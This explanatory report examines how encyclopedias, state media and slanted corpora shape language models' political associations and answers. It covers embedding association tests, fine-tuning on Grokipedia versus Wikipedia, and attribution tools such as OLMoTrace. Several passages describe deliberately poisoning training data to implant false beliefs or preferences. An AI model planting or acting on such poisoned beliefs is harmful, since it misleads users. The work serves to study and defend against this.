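Slocum, Zhang and their colleagues wrote false documents specifically to change a model. To learn how real encyclopedias affect models, researchers can train the same kind of model on two of them and compare the results. Very few have done so, and most of their work predates modern chatbots and uses word embeddings, which are far simpler than language models. In November 2026, however, researchers published a comparison of chat models trained on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia.

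### The association test

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word. A program such as word2vec processes a corpus and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. "Purse" ends up nearer to "handbag" than to "airplane". The program learns only from its corpus, so the same word can have different neighbours when the program is trained on different encyclopedias.

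Researchers measure nearness with cosine similarity, the score that Triedman and Mantzarlis used to compare passages. To find out whether the writers of a corpus use a word favourably, they choose a list of positive words and a list of negative ones and calculate:

association = average cosine with the positive words − average cosine with the negative words

If "protest" has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with "stability" and 0.5 with "chaos" in one encyclopedia, its association is the difference, −0.3. If the similarities in another encyclopedia are 0.4 and 0.3, the association is +0.1, so the second encyclopedia's writers use the word in more favourable contexts.

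The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) extends this to groups of words. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth, 2022) describes a common version that checks whether career words are nearer to male terms than family words are. It subtracts the family words' average from the career words' average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out all the words are. The score runs from −2 to 2, and 0 means no difference.

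Suppose "salary" and "office" are nearer to male terms than to female terms by 0.12 and 0.08, and "wedding" and "children" are nearer to female terms by 0.06 and 0.10. The averages are 0.10 and −0.08, the standard deviation is 0.092, and the score is 1.95, close to the maximum. The score would be the same if every difference were a tenth as large, so a high score shows that the two pairs of words separate cleanly but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

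### Wikipedia, Conservapedia and RationalWiki

In *Identifying biases in politically biased Wikis through word embeddings*, Knoche, Popović and colleagues (2019) trained separate embeddings on Wikipedia, Conservapedia and RationalWiki and ran association tests on each. According to a summary by Spliethöver and colleagues, all three had similar biases about gender, race and religion, but to varying degrees. Besides associations with careers and families, such tests typically check whether European-American names are nearer to pleasant words than African-American names are, and likewise for Christian and Islamic terms.

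An association test for gender bias detects habits of English that writers with opposing politics share, so the similarity between the three sites does not mean that their politics are similar. Conservapedia and RationalWiki disagree about whether abortion raises the risk of breast cancer, but the test does not measure that disagreement.

The differences in degree are hard to interpret because the sites differ so much in size. Spliethöver and colleagues note that a widely used word2vec model was trained on 100 billion tokens. Conservapedia may have only about 59 million, and RationalWiki probably has fewer. Word2vec produces poor embeddings for words that appear in only a few sentences, and the test leaves out words that never occur in the corpus. A small wiki's score for a list of first names could therefore depend on very little text.

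More text does not fully solve the problem. Spliethöver and colleagues collected over 500,000 articles from 47 American news outlets and compared the test's results with what psychologists have found about liberal and conservative attitudes. Results from standard embeddings matched those findings poorly, and newer kinds did better but still did not match them fully. The mismatch may partly reflect the researchers' assumption that an outlet's articles express the same stereotypes as people who share its politics.

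### Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, tested political concepts directly, using publicly released word2vec embeddings that other researchers had trained on Baidu Baike and on the Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu Baike then had 16 times as many entries as the Chinese Wikipedia. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders and the military, it accepted only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the protests of June 1989, the site automatically returned an error.

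The researchers chose ten categories of target words. For most categories, three native speakers agreed on a central word, such as "election", took the 50 nearest words from each encyclopedia and kept those that belonged to the category. The researchers measured the target words' associations with two pairs of lists. One pair, based on research into Communist Party propaganda, set words for stability and prosperity against words for chaos and decline. The other pair came from a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words.

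The score for each category was:

effect size = (average association in Baidu Baike − average association in Wikipedia) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Yang and Roberts then repeated the comparison using the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, instead of Baidu Baike. In the table, a negative number means the text was less favourable to the category than Wikipedia was.

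| Category | Baidu Baike, propaganda words | Baidu Baike, general words | *People's Daily*, propaganda words | *People's Daily*, general words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.97 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
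| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Leaders the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.29 |

For Baidu Baike, 18 of the 20 scores are in the direction that Yang and Roberts predicted from party propaganda, and 14 of those would be unlikely to arise by chance. The largest scores are those about the party itself. Most of the scores are similar to those for the *People's Daily*, but the newspaper is clearly further from Wikipedia in its general vocabulary about freedom, democracy and elections.

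The people the party denounces, such as the dissident Liu Xiaobo and the Dalai Lama, don't fit the pattern. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike has too little text about them for a model to form strong associations with their names. Two thirds of 18 such people had more pages linking to them on the Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. If that is right, censors who remove a subject leave a model with little to learn about it, favourable or not. The weak result for historical events may simply reflect a list that mixes episodes the party celebrates, such as the Long March, with disasters such as the Great Leap Forward.

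Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias. Censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what they know, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain. For a developer choosing between the two, the difference in the text matters more than its cause.

To find out whether the difference affects a practical task, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier to label news headlines as positive or negative, using about 5,000 general Chinese headlines they had labelled by hand. They made one version of each with Baidu Baike's embeddings and another with Wikipedia's, keeping everything else the same. They then tested the classifiers on more than 12,600 Google News headlines that contained the target words.

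The choice of encyclopedia hardly affected overall accuracy. The best kind of classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. But the two versions made different mistakes. The classifiers tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and protests more negatively with Baidu Baike's embeddings than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about party leaders more positively. There was little consistent difference for headlines about social control, surveillance and historical events.

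In one headline, Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and the Wikipedia version of the simplest classifier labelled it positive, but the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. Wikipedia's embeddings also caused errors. The Wikipedia version labelled a headline about whether freedom was to blame for the spread of "cancel culture" as positive, but human readers labelled it negative.

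The effect was weaker in the most accurate classifier than in the simplest one. For headlines about freedom, the gap was 0.04 in the most accurate and 0.13 in the simplest, on the paper's scale. When Yang and Roberts added neutral headlines, the most accurate classifier no longer showed a clear gap for freedom, democracy, elections or protests, but it still showed one for party leaders. Three classifiers are too few to establish a trend, but slanted embeddings may affect a classifier less when it can learn more from its training examples.

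Developers now rarely build chatbots on ready-made word embeddings, but they still train models on the same encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) describes TigerBot-wiki, a training corpus filtered from that encyclopedia. If a developer tested only the overall accuracy of a model trained on such text, they could miss a political difference like the one in the headline experiment.

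### The same question about Wikipedia

The Chinese study used Wikipedia as its baseline, but Wikipedia's text could also pass a slant on to models. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) measured the sentiment of English Wikipedia articles towards 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, journalists and organisations. He sampled paragraphs containing each term and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the sentiment towards it as positive, neutral or negative, producing about 175,000 labels.

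Mentions of right-leaning figures were somewhat more negative among recent American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and among the prime ministers of several Western countries. There was no such difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

Rozado then trained word2vec on all of English Wikipedia as of October 2022. Left-leaning names were typically closer to positive words, and right-leaning names were closer to negative ones. He made the same measurements with an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, and found a mild to moderate correlation between the two models' associations.

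Bayer (2024) published the main reply, also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, in The Signpost, a newspaper run by Wikipedia's volunteers. Bayer considered the report worth taking seriously but pointed out that Rozado had not compared GPT-3.5's labels with those of human raters. Rozado had only checked that GPT-3.5 labeled words such as "prosperity" positive and words such as "disease" negative.

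Some labels in the published data look doubtful. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled a paragraph positive towards the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, although the paragraph contained little about the institute except who its president was. Random errors like this would make a difference between left and right harder to see rather than create one. Errors would be a bigger problem if GPT-3.5 were more likely to label text as critical of one side than the other.

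Bayer also questioned the standard of neutrality. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations are American, while Wikipedia's contributors come from all over the world. Rozado's test assumes that an unbiased encyclopedia would be equally positive about both sides. Wikipedia's policy instead asks editors to represent the views in reliable sources in proportion, so an article that follows the policy will be more negative about a politician whom those sources criticise more. Conservatives may answer that editors are also biased in judging which sources are reliable.

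In July 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation issued draft guidelines for researchers who study Wikipedia's neutrality. In *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025), published by the University of Technology Sydney, a former member of the foundation's advisory board objected that the guidelines told researchers what to study and how to interpret their results.

If articles use more negative words near Republicans' names, a model trained on them can pick up that association whether or not the wording is fair, and whether it began with Wikipedia's editors or with the newspapers they cited.

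Rozado's correlation is weak evidence that OpenAI's model got its associations from Wikipedia. He can rule out the reverse, because OpenAI's models could hardly have shaped Wikipedia by 2022, but he accepts that something else may have influenced both. News coverage is an obvious candidate, since Wikipedia's editors cite it and OpenAI's training data almost certainly included a lot of it. Training embeddings on news articles alone would help test this, by showing whether they match OpenAI's just as well. In addition, the model he tested is a product for search and text comparison, separate from the one that writes ChatGPT's answers.

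The more recent *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found a much stronger correlation, 0.88, between the positions that training documents took on eight policy issues and the positions of models trained on them. Most of the models already showed this match before post-training. But the study has a similar limitation, because its pretraining corpora took very similar positions. A model that matches its own corpus will therefore tend to match the others. To show what one encyclopedia contributes, researchers have to change only that encyclopedia in the training data.

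### Chat models trained on Grokipedia

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) two of Alibaba's chat models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on encyclopedia articles about politics and politicians. They selected 52,304 articles that exist on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, then trained one version of each model on Wikipedia's text and another on Grokipedia's. The smaller model trained on about 165 million tokens and the larger on about 172 million. They used QLoRA, a method that keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

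The test was a series of debates about the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on economic and social issues. A language model played a user who argued for a fixed position over five turns. Left-wing and right-wing users each argued for and against every statement in separate debates, using arguments typical of their politics. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it expands the state. Other language models judged whether the tested model had accepted the user's argument by the end.

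The researchers calculated how much more often each model accepted left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users', after adjusting for the position defended and other features of the debate.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 points | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 points | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

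Training on Grokipedia almost eliminated both models' preference for left-wing users. The figure of −1.2 is too close to zero to show a preference for right-wing users. The rightward lean that Koch and Posztos found in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans may partly explain the drop after training on Grokipedia. The preference for left-wing users also fell after training on Wikipedia, particularly in the larger model, so some of the change may come from training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. The versions trained on the two encyclopedias differed by 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger.

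This is the best direct evidence that an alternative encyclopedia can change a modern model's political behaviour. But it measures how a model responds to arguments it is given, not how it answers neutral questions. It also doesn't show that the Grokipedia versions were more accurate or less biased overall. Accepting left-wing and right-wing arguments equally is fair only if the arguments were equally good. Human annotators checked whether the generated arguments were of comparable quality, but that is hard to judge on political subjects.

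Elbouanani and colleagues also concentrated the end of training on one encyclopedia, which would be a tiny share of the corpus in pretraining. They appear to have fine-tuned each model once per encyclopedia, so their margins of error don't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Grokipedia's machine-written style could also affect a model trained on it, independently of its slant.

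### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a comparison in which modern language models are pretrained from scratch with one encyclopedia swapped for another. There also appears to be no published comparison of a modern language model trained on Conservapedia, Infogalactic, RationalWiki or Ruwiki with one trained on Wikipedia.

Researchers could test this by training two groups of models on the same web text, adding Wikipedia articles for one group and the matching Grokipedia articles for the other, with equal token counts. They would need to remove copies of Wikipedia from the shared text, or both groups would learn Wikipedia's version. A further run with those copies left in would show how much they dilute Grokipedia's effect in practice.

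*Persona Perspectives* (2026) carefully matched the text used to train its two word2vec models, one liberal and one conservative. Each model learned from exactly 69,087,676 tokens. The researchers balanced the partisan news in the two corpora year by year, and no outlet supplied more than half of a side's news tokens in any year. They also trained the models several times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

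A third group of models could train on Wikipedia articles that another language model had rewritten without changing their meaning. If that group behaved like the Grokipedia group, the cause would be machine-written style rather than Grokipedia's editorial line.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained their models on 100 billion tokens, and a similar scale would be enough for a first attempt. In a corpus that size, an encyclopedia with a 0.1% share would contribute 100 million tokens, or about 33,000 articles of 3,000 tokens each. Repeating the experiment at 0.01% and 1% would show how quickly the effect grows with the encyclopedia's share.

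The factual test would use questions on which the two encyclopedias disagree and an independent source gives the answer. Suppose the Grokipedia models gave Grokipedia's answer to 30% of these questions and the Wikipedia models did so for 22%. That difference of eight percentage points would be weak evidence of an effect if two Wikipedia models trained from different random starts differed by seven. Questions on which the encyclopedias agree would show whether both groups of models had learned the subjects equally well.

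For the political test, researchers could combine neutral questions with debates like those of Elbouanani and colleagues. Testing both groups before and after identical post-training would show how much of any difference remains in a finished chatbot.

Ruwiki would allow a cleaner comparison than Grokipedia, because nearly all of Ruwiki's articles in 2023 were exact copies of the Russian Wikipedia's. Researchers could train two groups of models on the same Russian corpus, except that one group would get Wikipedia's version of the articles Ruwiki's editors changed and the other would get Ruwiki's. Apart from chance, any difference between the models would then come from those edits. The test could include two questions about the lake Zburevsky Kut, one in neutral language and one in the Russian government's vocabulary.

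## Evidence linking slanted training text to the answers of large models

No one has traced the influence of an alternative encyclopedia from its editors to a chatbot's answers. The closest evidence concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for state media text in training data, tested its effect on a model, and checked whether commercial chatbots showed the same effect. Two of them, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had earlier compared word embeddings from Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia.

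### From Chinese state media to chatbots

The researchers compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned corpus made from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most of these articles ran in newspapers and followed a script from the central government. The rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

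The researchers counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state article. If two texts are of equal length and repeat no sequences, a score of 0.2 means that a fifth of the sequences in each also appear in the other. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Of those that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

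About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term.

Documents matching state text were about 41 times as common as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia's website and 16 times as common as pages from Baidu's sites, which include Baidu Baike. But these comparisons count state text wherever it appears and encyclopedia text only at its original address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as state text, they matched 0.13% of the documents, which reduces the ratio from 41 to 12.

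Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a search by web address would have missed most of them. Most of the documents shared only some passages with a state article, and the researchers think official phrasing has spread widely across the Chinese web.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested their models for memorised text. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state media and compared its continuation with the real ending:

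score = single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other / length of the longer text

A phrase counted as memorised if the score was below 0.4, which allows up to seven changes in a 20-character ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were not easier to guess, since only 6% of their openings always had the same continuation in CulturaX, compared with 44% for the other phrases. These results are good evidence that the models trained on state-media wording, but they don't show that the wording affected the models' political answers.

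To test for such an effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news about similar topics from state-controlled papers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They gave all three the same English post-training and asked them 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer after the same post-training.

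After further training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the extra text had no effect. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, both the original model and the version trained on 64,000 examples of web text answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news called China a democracy.

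The 6,400 examples had at most 512 tokens each, for a total of at most 3.3 million. Slocum and colleagues needed a similar amount to implant a single false claim. In both experiments the slanted text came at the end of training, when it probably has more influence than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

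The scripted news had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese, so the researchers looked for a gap between languages in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers to hide which language each question had been in. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to the country, leader or institution concerned. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about other countries.

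When language models judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The gap also appeared when the researchers used questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

A gap between languages can have other causes. People writing in Chinese may be more positive about China than people writing in English, even without state influence. Results from the Llama version trained on ordinary web pages suggest this is part of the explanation. Developers may also post-train a model differently in each language.

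The researchers then asked models about 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country's institutions and leaders than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were more critical. The pattern did not hold for questions about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not simply reflect a more positive tone in those languages. The link to press freedom is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

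The researchers ran the audits between 2023 and early 2025. For a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test and the language comparisons with current models. All the models still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed state-media phrases much more often than the older models had. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable, relative to those in English, where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

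Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive and that each result could have a more innocent explanation. They argue that state media in the training data best explains all of them. The evidence has a large gap because the experiment that shows cause and effect used small open models, while the audits of commercial models show only correlations. No outsider can compare a commercial chatbot with a copy trained without state media.

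### The political make-up of open corpora

Most political text in a corpus comes from many unconnected writers rather than one government. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* measured the overall political balance of six datasets used to train open models. Two language models classified a sample of documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two settled disagreements.

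| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.66 |
| Dolma 3 | Main part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2's pretraining | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia's pretraining | 2.55 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3's post-training on better and worse answers | 4.47 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3's post-training on example answers | 6.29 |

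Neutral documents made up about 95% of the pretraining data and more than 97% of the post-training data. In a test on news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher. A ratio above one does not show that the left-leaning documents are inaccurate or that an even split would be fairer.

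The researchers also measured where each pretraining corpus stood on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare:

position = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents supported a policy and 40 opposed it, the position would be 0.2. To measure the models' positions on the same issues, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 ways and collected 30 answers for each.

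Before any post-training, the correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.92 for Olmo 3 and Dolma 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile. The Pythia result could be due to chance because the model gave so many unusable answers. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the paper describes the link as "associative rather than causal".

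Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked whether models align more closely with their training data or with public opinion. They used a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans gave their view of each of 32 US Supreme Court rulings. One case concerned whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The court sided with the churches, as did 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats in the survey.

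The researchers put the same questions to eight chat models. They also searched five open corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. Two Olmo models, the only ones known to have trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with it. Both were significantly closer to the corpus than to any group in the survey.

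The result was less clear for other models. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a corpus similar to its own and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o was also closer to three of the open corpora than to the public, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. A model's match with a corpus is therefore weak evidence that it learned its positions from that corpus.

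### What post-training adds and hides

Post-training can weaken a slant that a model learned in pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that training on example requests and answers left about 40% of a planted preference in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The trend may not continue in commercial models, which are far larger. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs survived post-training in a model with 7 billion parameters.

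The language used in post-training may matter too. When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect on answers in Chinese. The translation kept the examples' content the same, so an audit of that content would not have predicted the smaller effect.

Post-training can also add a slant. Olmo 3's post-training data contained a smaller share of political documents than its pretraining data, but those documents leaned further left. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese about international conflicts. It concluded that geopolitical bias first appeared in post-training and that the language of the question could amplify it.

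This seems to conflict with the match between corpora and models without post-training. One possible reason is that such models are hard to test. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that Llama and Olmo models without post-training did not give yes-or-no answers to direct political questions, so the researchers could not calculate a bias score. In a multiple-choice test, a model that chooses almost at random will look neutral whatever its corpus contained. Post-training may therefore reveal an existing slant by teaching the model to answer, and it may also create a new one.

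Two studies of other kinds of bias suggest that pretraining and post-training both contribute, though neither shows where a political slant comes from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the post-training data of two model families and measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same post-training data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that what it calls "deep" bias was mostly set in pretraining, while "shallow" bias grew at every later stage.

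A political test of a finished chatbot cannot separate the effect of its training text from other causes of slant. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions. DeepSeek could have produced this result by training on more state media, choosing different post-training examples, or adjusting the model to comply with Chinese law. A company can also change a chatbot's answers without retraining it. xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a change to the software behind Grok's responses had steered it towards a particular political topic.

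If a chatbot began to agree with Grokipedia, it would be hard to tell whether training on Grokipedia was the cause. Researchers would need to test the model at each stage of training, with search turned off. Even then, the agreement might come from news articles that were used both to train the model and to write Grokipedia.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Researchers can also start with an answer and search the training data for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Olmo models. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes these models, publishes all their training data. The training data for the largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

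OLMoTrace looks for exact wording. Its makers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It picks out the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, then calculates how unusual each one is:

rarity score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is one token's share of the training data, so a long stretch of uncommon words has a very low score. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, 23 of them for a 450-token answer. It then shows up to ten documents that contain each stretch, ranked by relevance to the conversation. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds. For most web pages, the user can see the original address.

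If an Olmo model repeated an unusual sentence about evolution and OLMoTrace found it only on Conservapedia's website, that would be a good reason to suspect the site was the source, but not proof. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, because a model could have produced the same words after training on other pages.

Forks are harder to trace. A sentence that Infogalactic copied from Wikipedia may appear on dozens of sites. If there are more than ten, the tool shows a random ten, which may not include Infogalactic. A sentence that a fork's editors changed is more useful for tracing, provided the model repeats the changed words exactly.

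The search can miss paraphrased text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the matching text. It would probably have the same trouble when a chatbot puts an encyclopedia's claim in its own words. No search for matching text can detect the influence of something an encyclopedia left out.

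Influence functions do not depend on matching words. They estimate how a model's predictions would change if its developers retrained it without a particular document. In a common version, the calculation is:

increase in penalty ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

The penalty is the one used in pretraining, so an increase means the answer would become less likely without the document. Here *n* is the number of training documents. Each *g* lists how the penalty on a text responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters, and *H* describes how the effects of those changes interact. If the same parameter changes make both the document and the answer more likely, the result is usually positive.

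A researcher could add up the results for every Conservapedia page and compare the total with Wikipedia's. But this requires computing *g* for each document, and *H* is far too large to compute exactly for a modern model. Liu and colleagues considered the method impractical for trillions of tokens. Approximations have since made the method possible on parts of large models' training data.

The estimates are also unreliable for this purpose. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested them on pretraining data and found that the highest-ranked documents were usually relevant but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. A high-ranking page about evolution might therefore share a subject with the answer without making the same claim. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting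 documents.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant text also makes these methods less accurate. If a corpus contains 40 near-copies of an article, removing one will hardly change the model, even if the 40 together have a large effect. To study a fork, researchers would need to estimate the combined effect of all the copies of a changed passage, then check the estimate by retraining a small model without them.

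### How far this applies to encyclopedias

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that is spoken mainly in one country and has little other training text. A smaller study of official vaccination schedules suggested that the same pattern can apply to institutions other than state media.

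English-language alternative encyclopedias meet these conditions poorly. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The table gives estimates, based on that figure, of the shares Grokipedia and Conservapedia would have if a developer included them as fully as Wikipedia.

| Text | Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with Chinese state media | Chinese part of CulturaX | 1.64% |
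| Baidu's sites | Chinese part of CulturaX | About 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | Dolma 3 | 0.067% |
| Grokipedia, with six million articles | Similar to Dolma 3 | About 0.06% |
| Conservapedia, with 59,300 articles | Similar to Dolma 3 | About 0.0006% |

By this estimate, Conservapedia would supply about one in 3,800 of the right-leaning documents in a corpus like Dolma 3, so removing it would not noticeably change the corpus's political balance. Conservapedia could still affect a model's answers on subjects that few other sites cover.

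Grokipedia could supply almost as many documents as Wikipedia, but that is still less than a twenty-fifth of state media's share of the Chinese corpus. Its articles also aren't repeated the way a government script is when hundreds of newspapers print it, and there is far more independent writing in English to counterbalance them. The Chinese results therefore make it plausible that Grokipedia would have an effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

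Ruwiki, Qiuwen Baike and Baidu Baike are closer to the conditions Waight and colleagues describe, because state media and other local sites repeat much of the same official wording. This repetition also makes it harder to isolate an encyclopedia's effect on a model. If a model trained on CulturaX favoured the Chinese government, state news would be a more likely cause than Baidu Baike, because the corpus contains much more of it.

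## Chatbots that cite Grokipedia when they search the web

Grokipedia might supply one in every 1,700 documents in a training corpus, but a chatbot that searches the web reads only a few pages before it answers, so a single Grokipedia article among them can affect the answer straight away.

### From a question to a cited page

When a user asks a chatbot who controls an Iranian foundation, for example, the model first decides whether to search. If it searches, it usually rewrites the question as one or more shorter queries, perhaps the foundation's name plus "ownership" and then its chairman's name.

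A search engine ranks the pages in its index for each query, using their words, the links to them and many signals that search companies keep secret. Google and Bing both began indexing Grokipedia within a week of its launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Are Indexing Grokipedia* (2025). Grokipedia ranks poorly on most subjects. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), a report for the search-data company Ahrefs, gave its average position in search results as about 41st, compared with 12th for Wikipedia. About 8,000 other websites linked to Grokipedia, and two million linked to Wikipedia.

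Chatbots often cite pages that someone searching Google would be unlikely to see. For 15,000 prompts, Ahrefs' *Only 12% of AI Cited URLs Rank in Google's Top 10* (2025) compared the links in chatbots' answers with Google's results. Only 12% of the pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot cited were in Google's top ten. For Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, the figure was nearly a third. Chatbots rewrite the user's prompt into search queries that bring up different pages, which probably explains much of the difference from Google's results.

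The software then picks out relevant passages, commonly by splitting each page into short sections, turning the sections and the query into embeddings, and keeping the sections with the highest cosine similarity to the query. This score measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true, so a Wikipedia paragraph and a copy with one altered date will score almost the same.

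Finally, the software gives the model the chosen passages, the model writes an answer, and the chatbot adds links. A link doesn't prove that a particular sentence came from that page, and a page can influence an answer without being linked. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) reports that eight AI search tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time when asked to identify the news articles that excerpts came from, though current tools may do better.

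A simple calculation shows why obscure subjects favour an encyclopedia. Suppose the software has room for ten pages and is equally likely to choose any relevant page:

chance of selection = places available / relevant pages

If a chatbot picked 10 pages at random, an encyclopedia's article would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being included for a famous event discussed on 100,000 pages, but a 10 in 12 chance, or 83%, for the Iranian foundation if only 12 pages discuss it. Real search engines favour well-linked pages, so Grokipedia's chance on the famous event is even lower. A low rank matters much less for the foundation because there are so few other pages.

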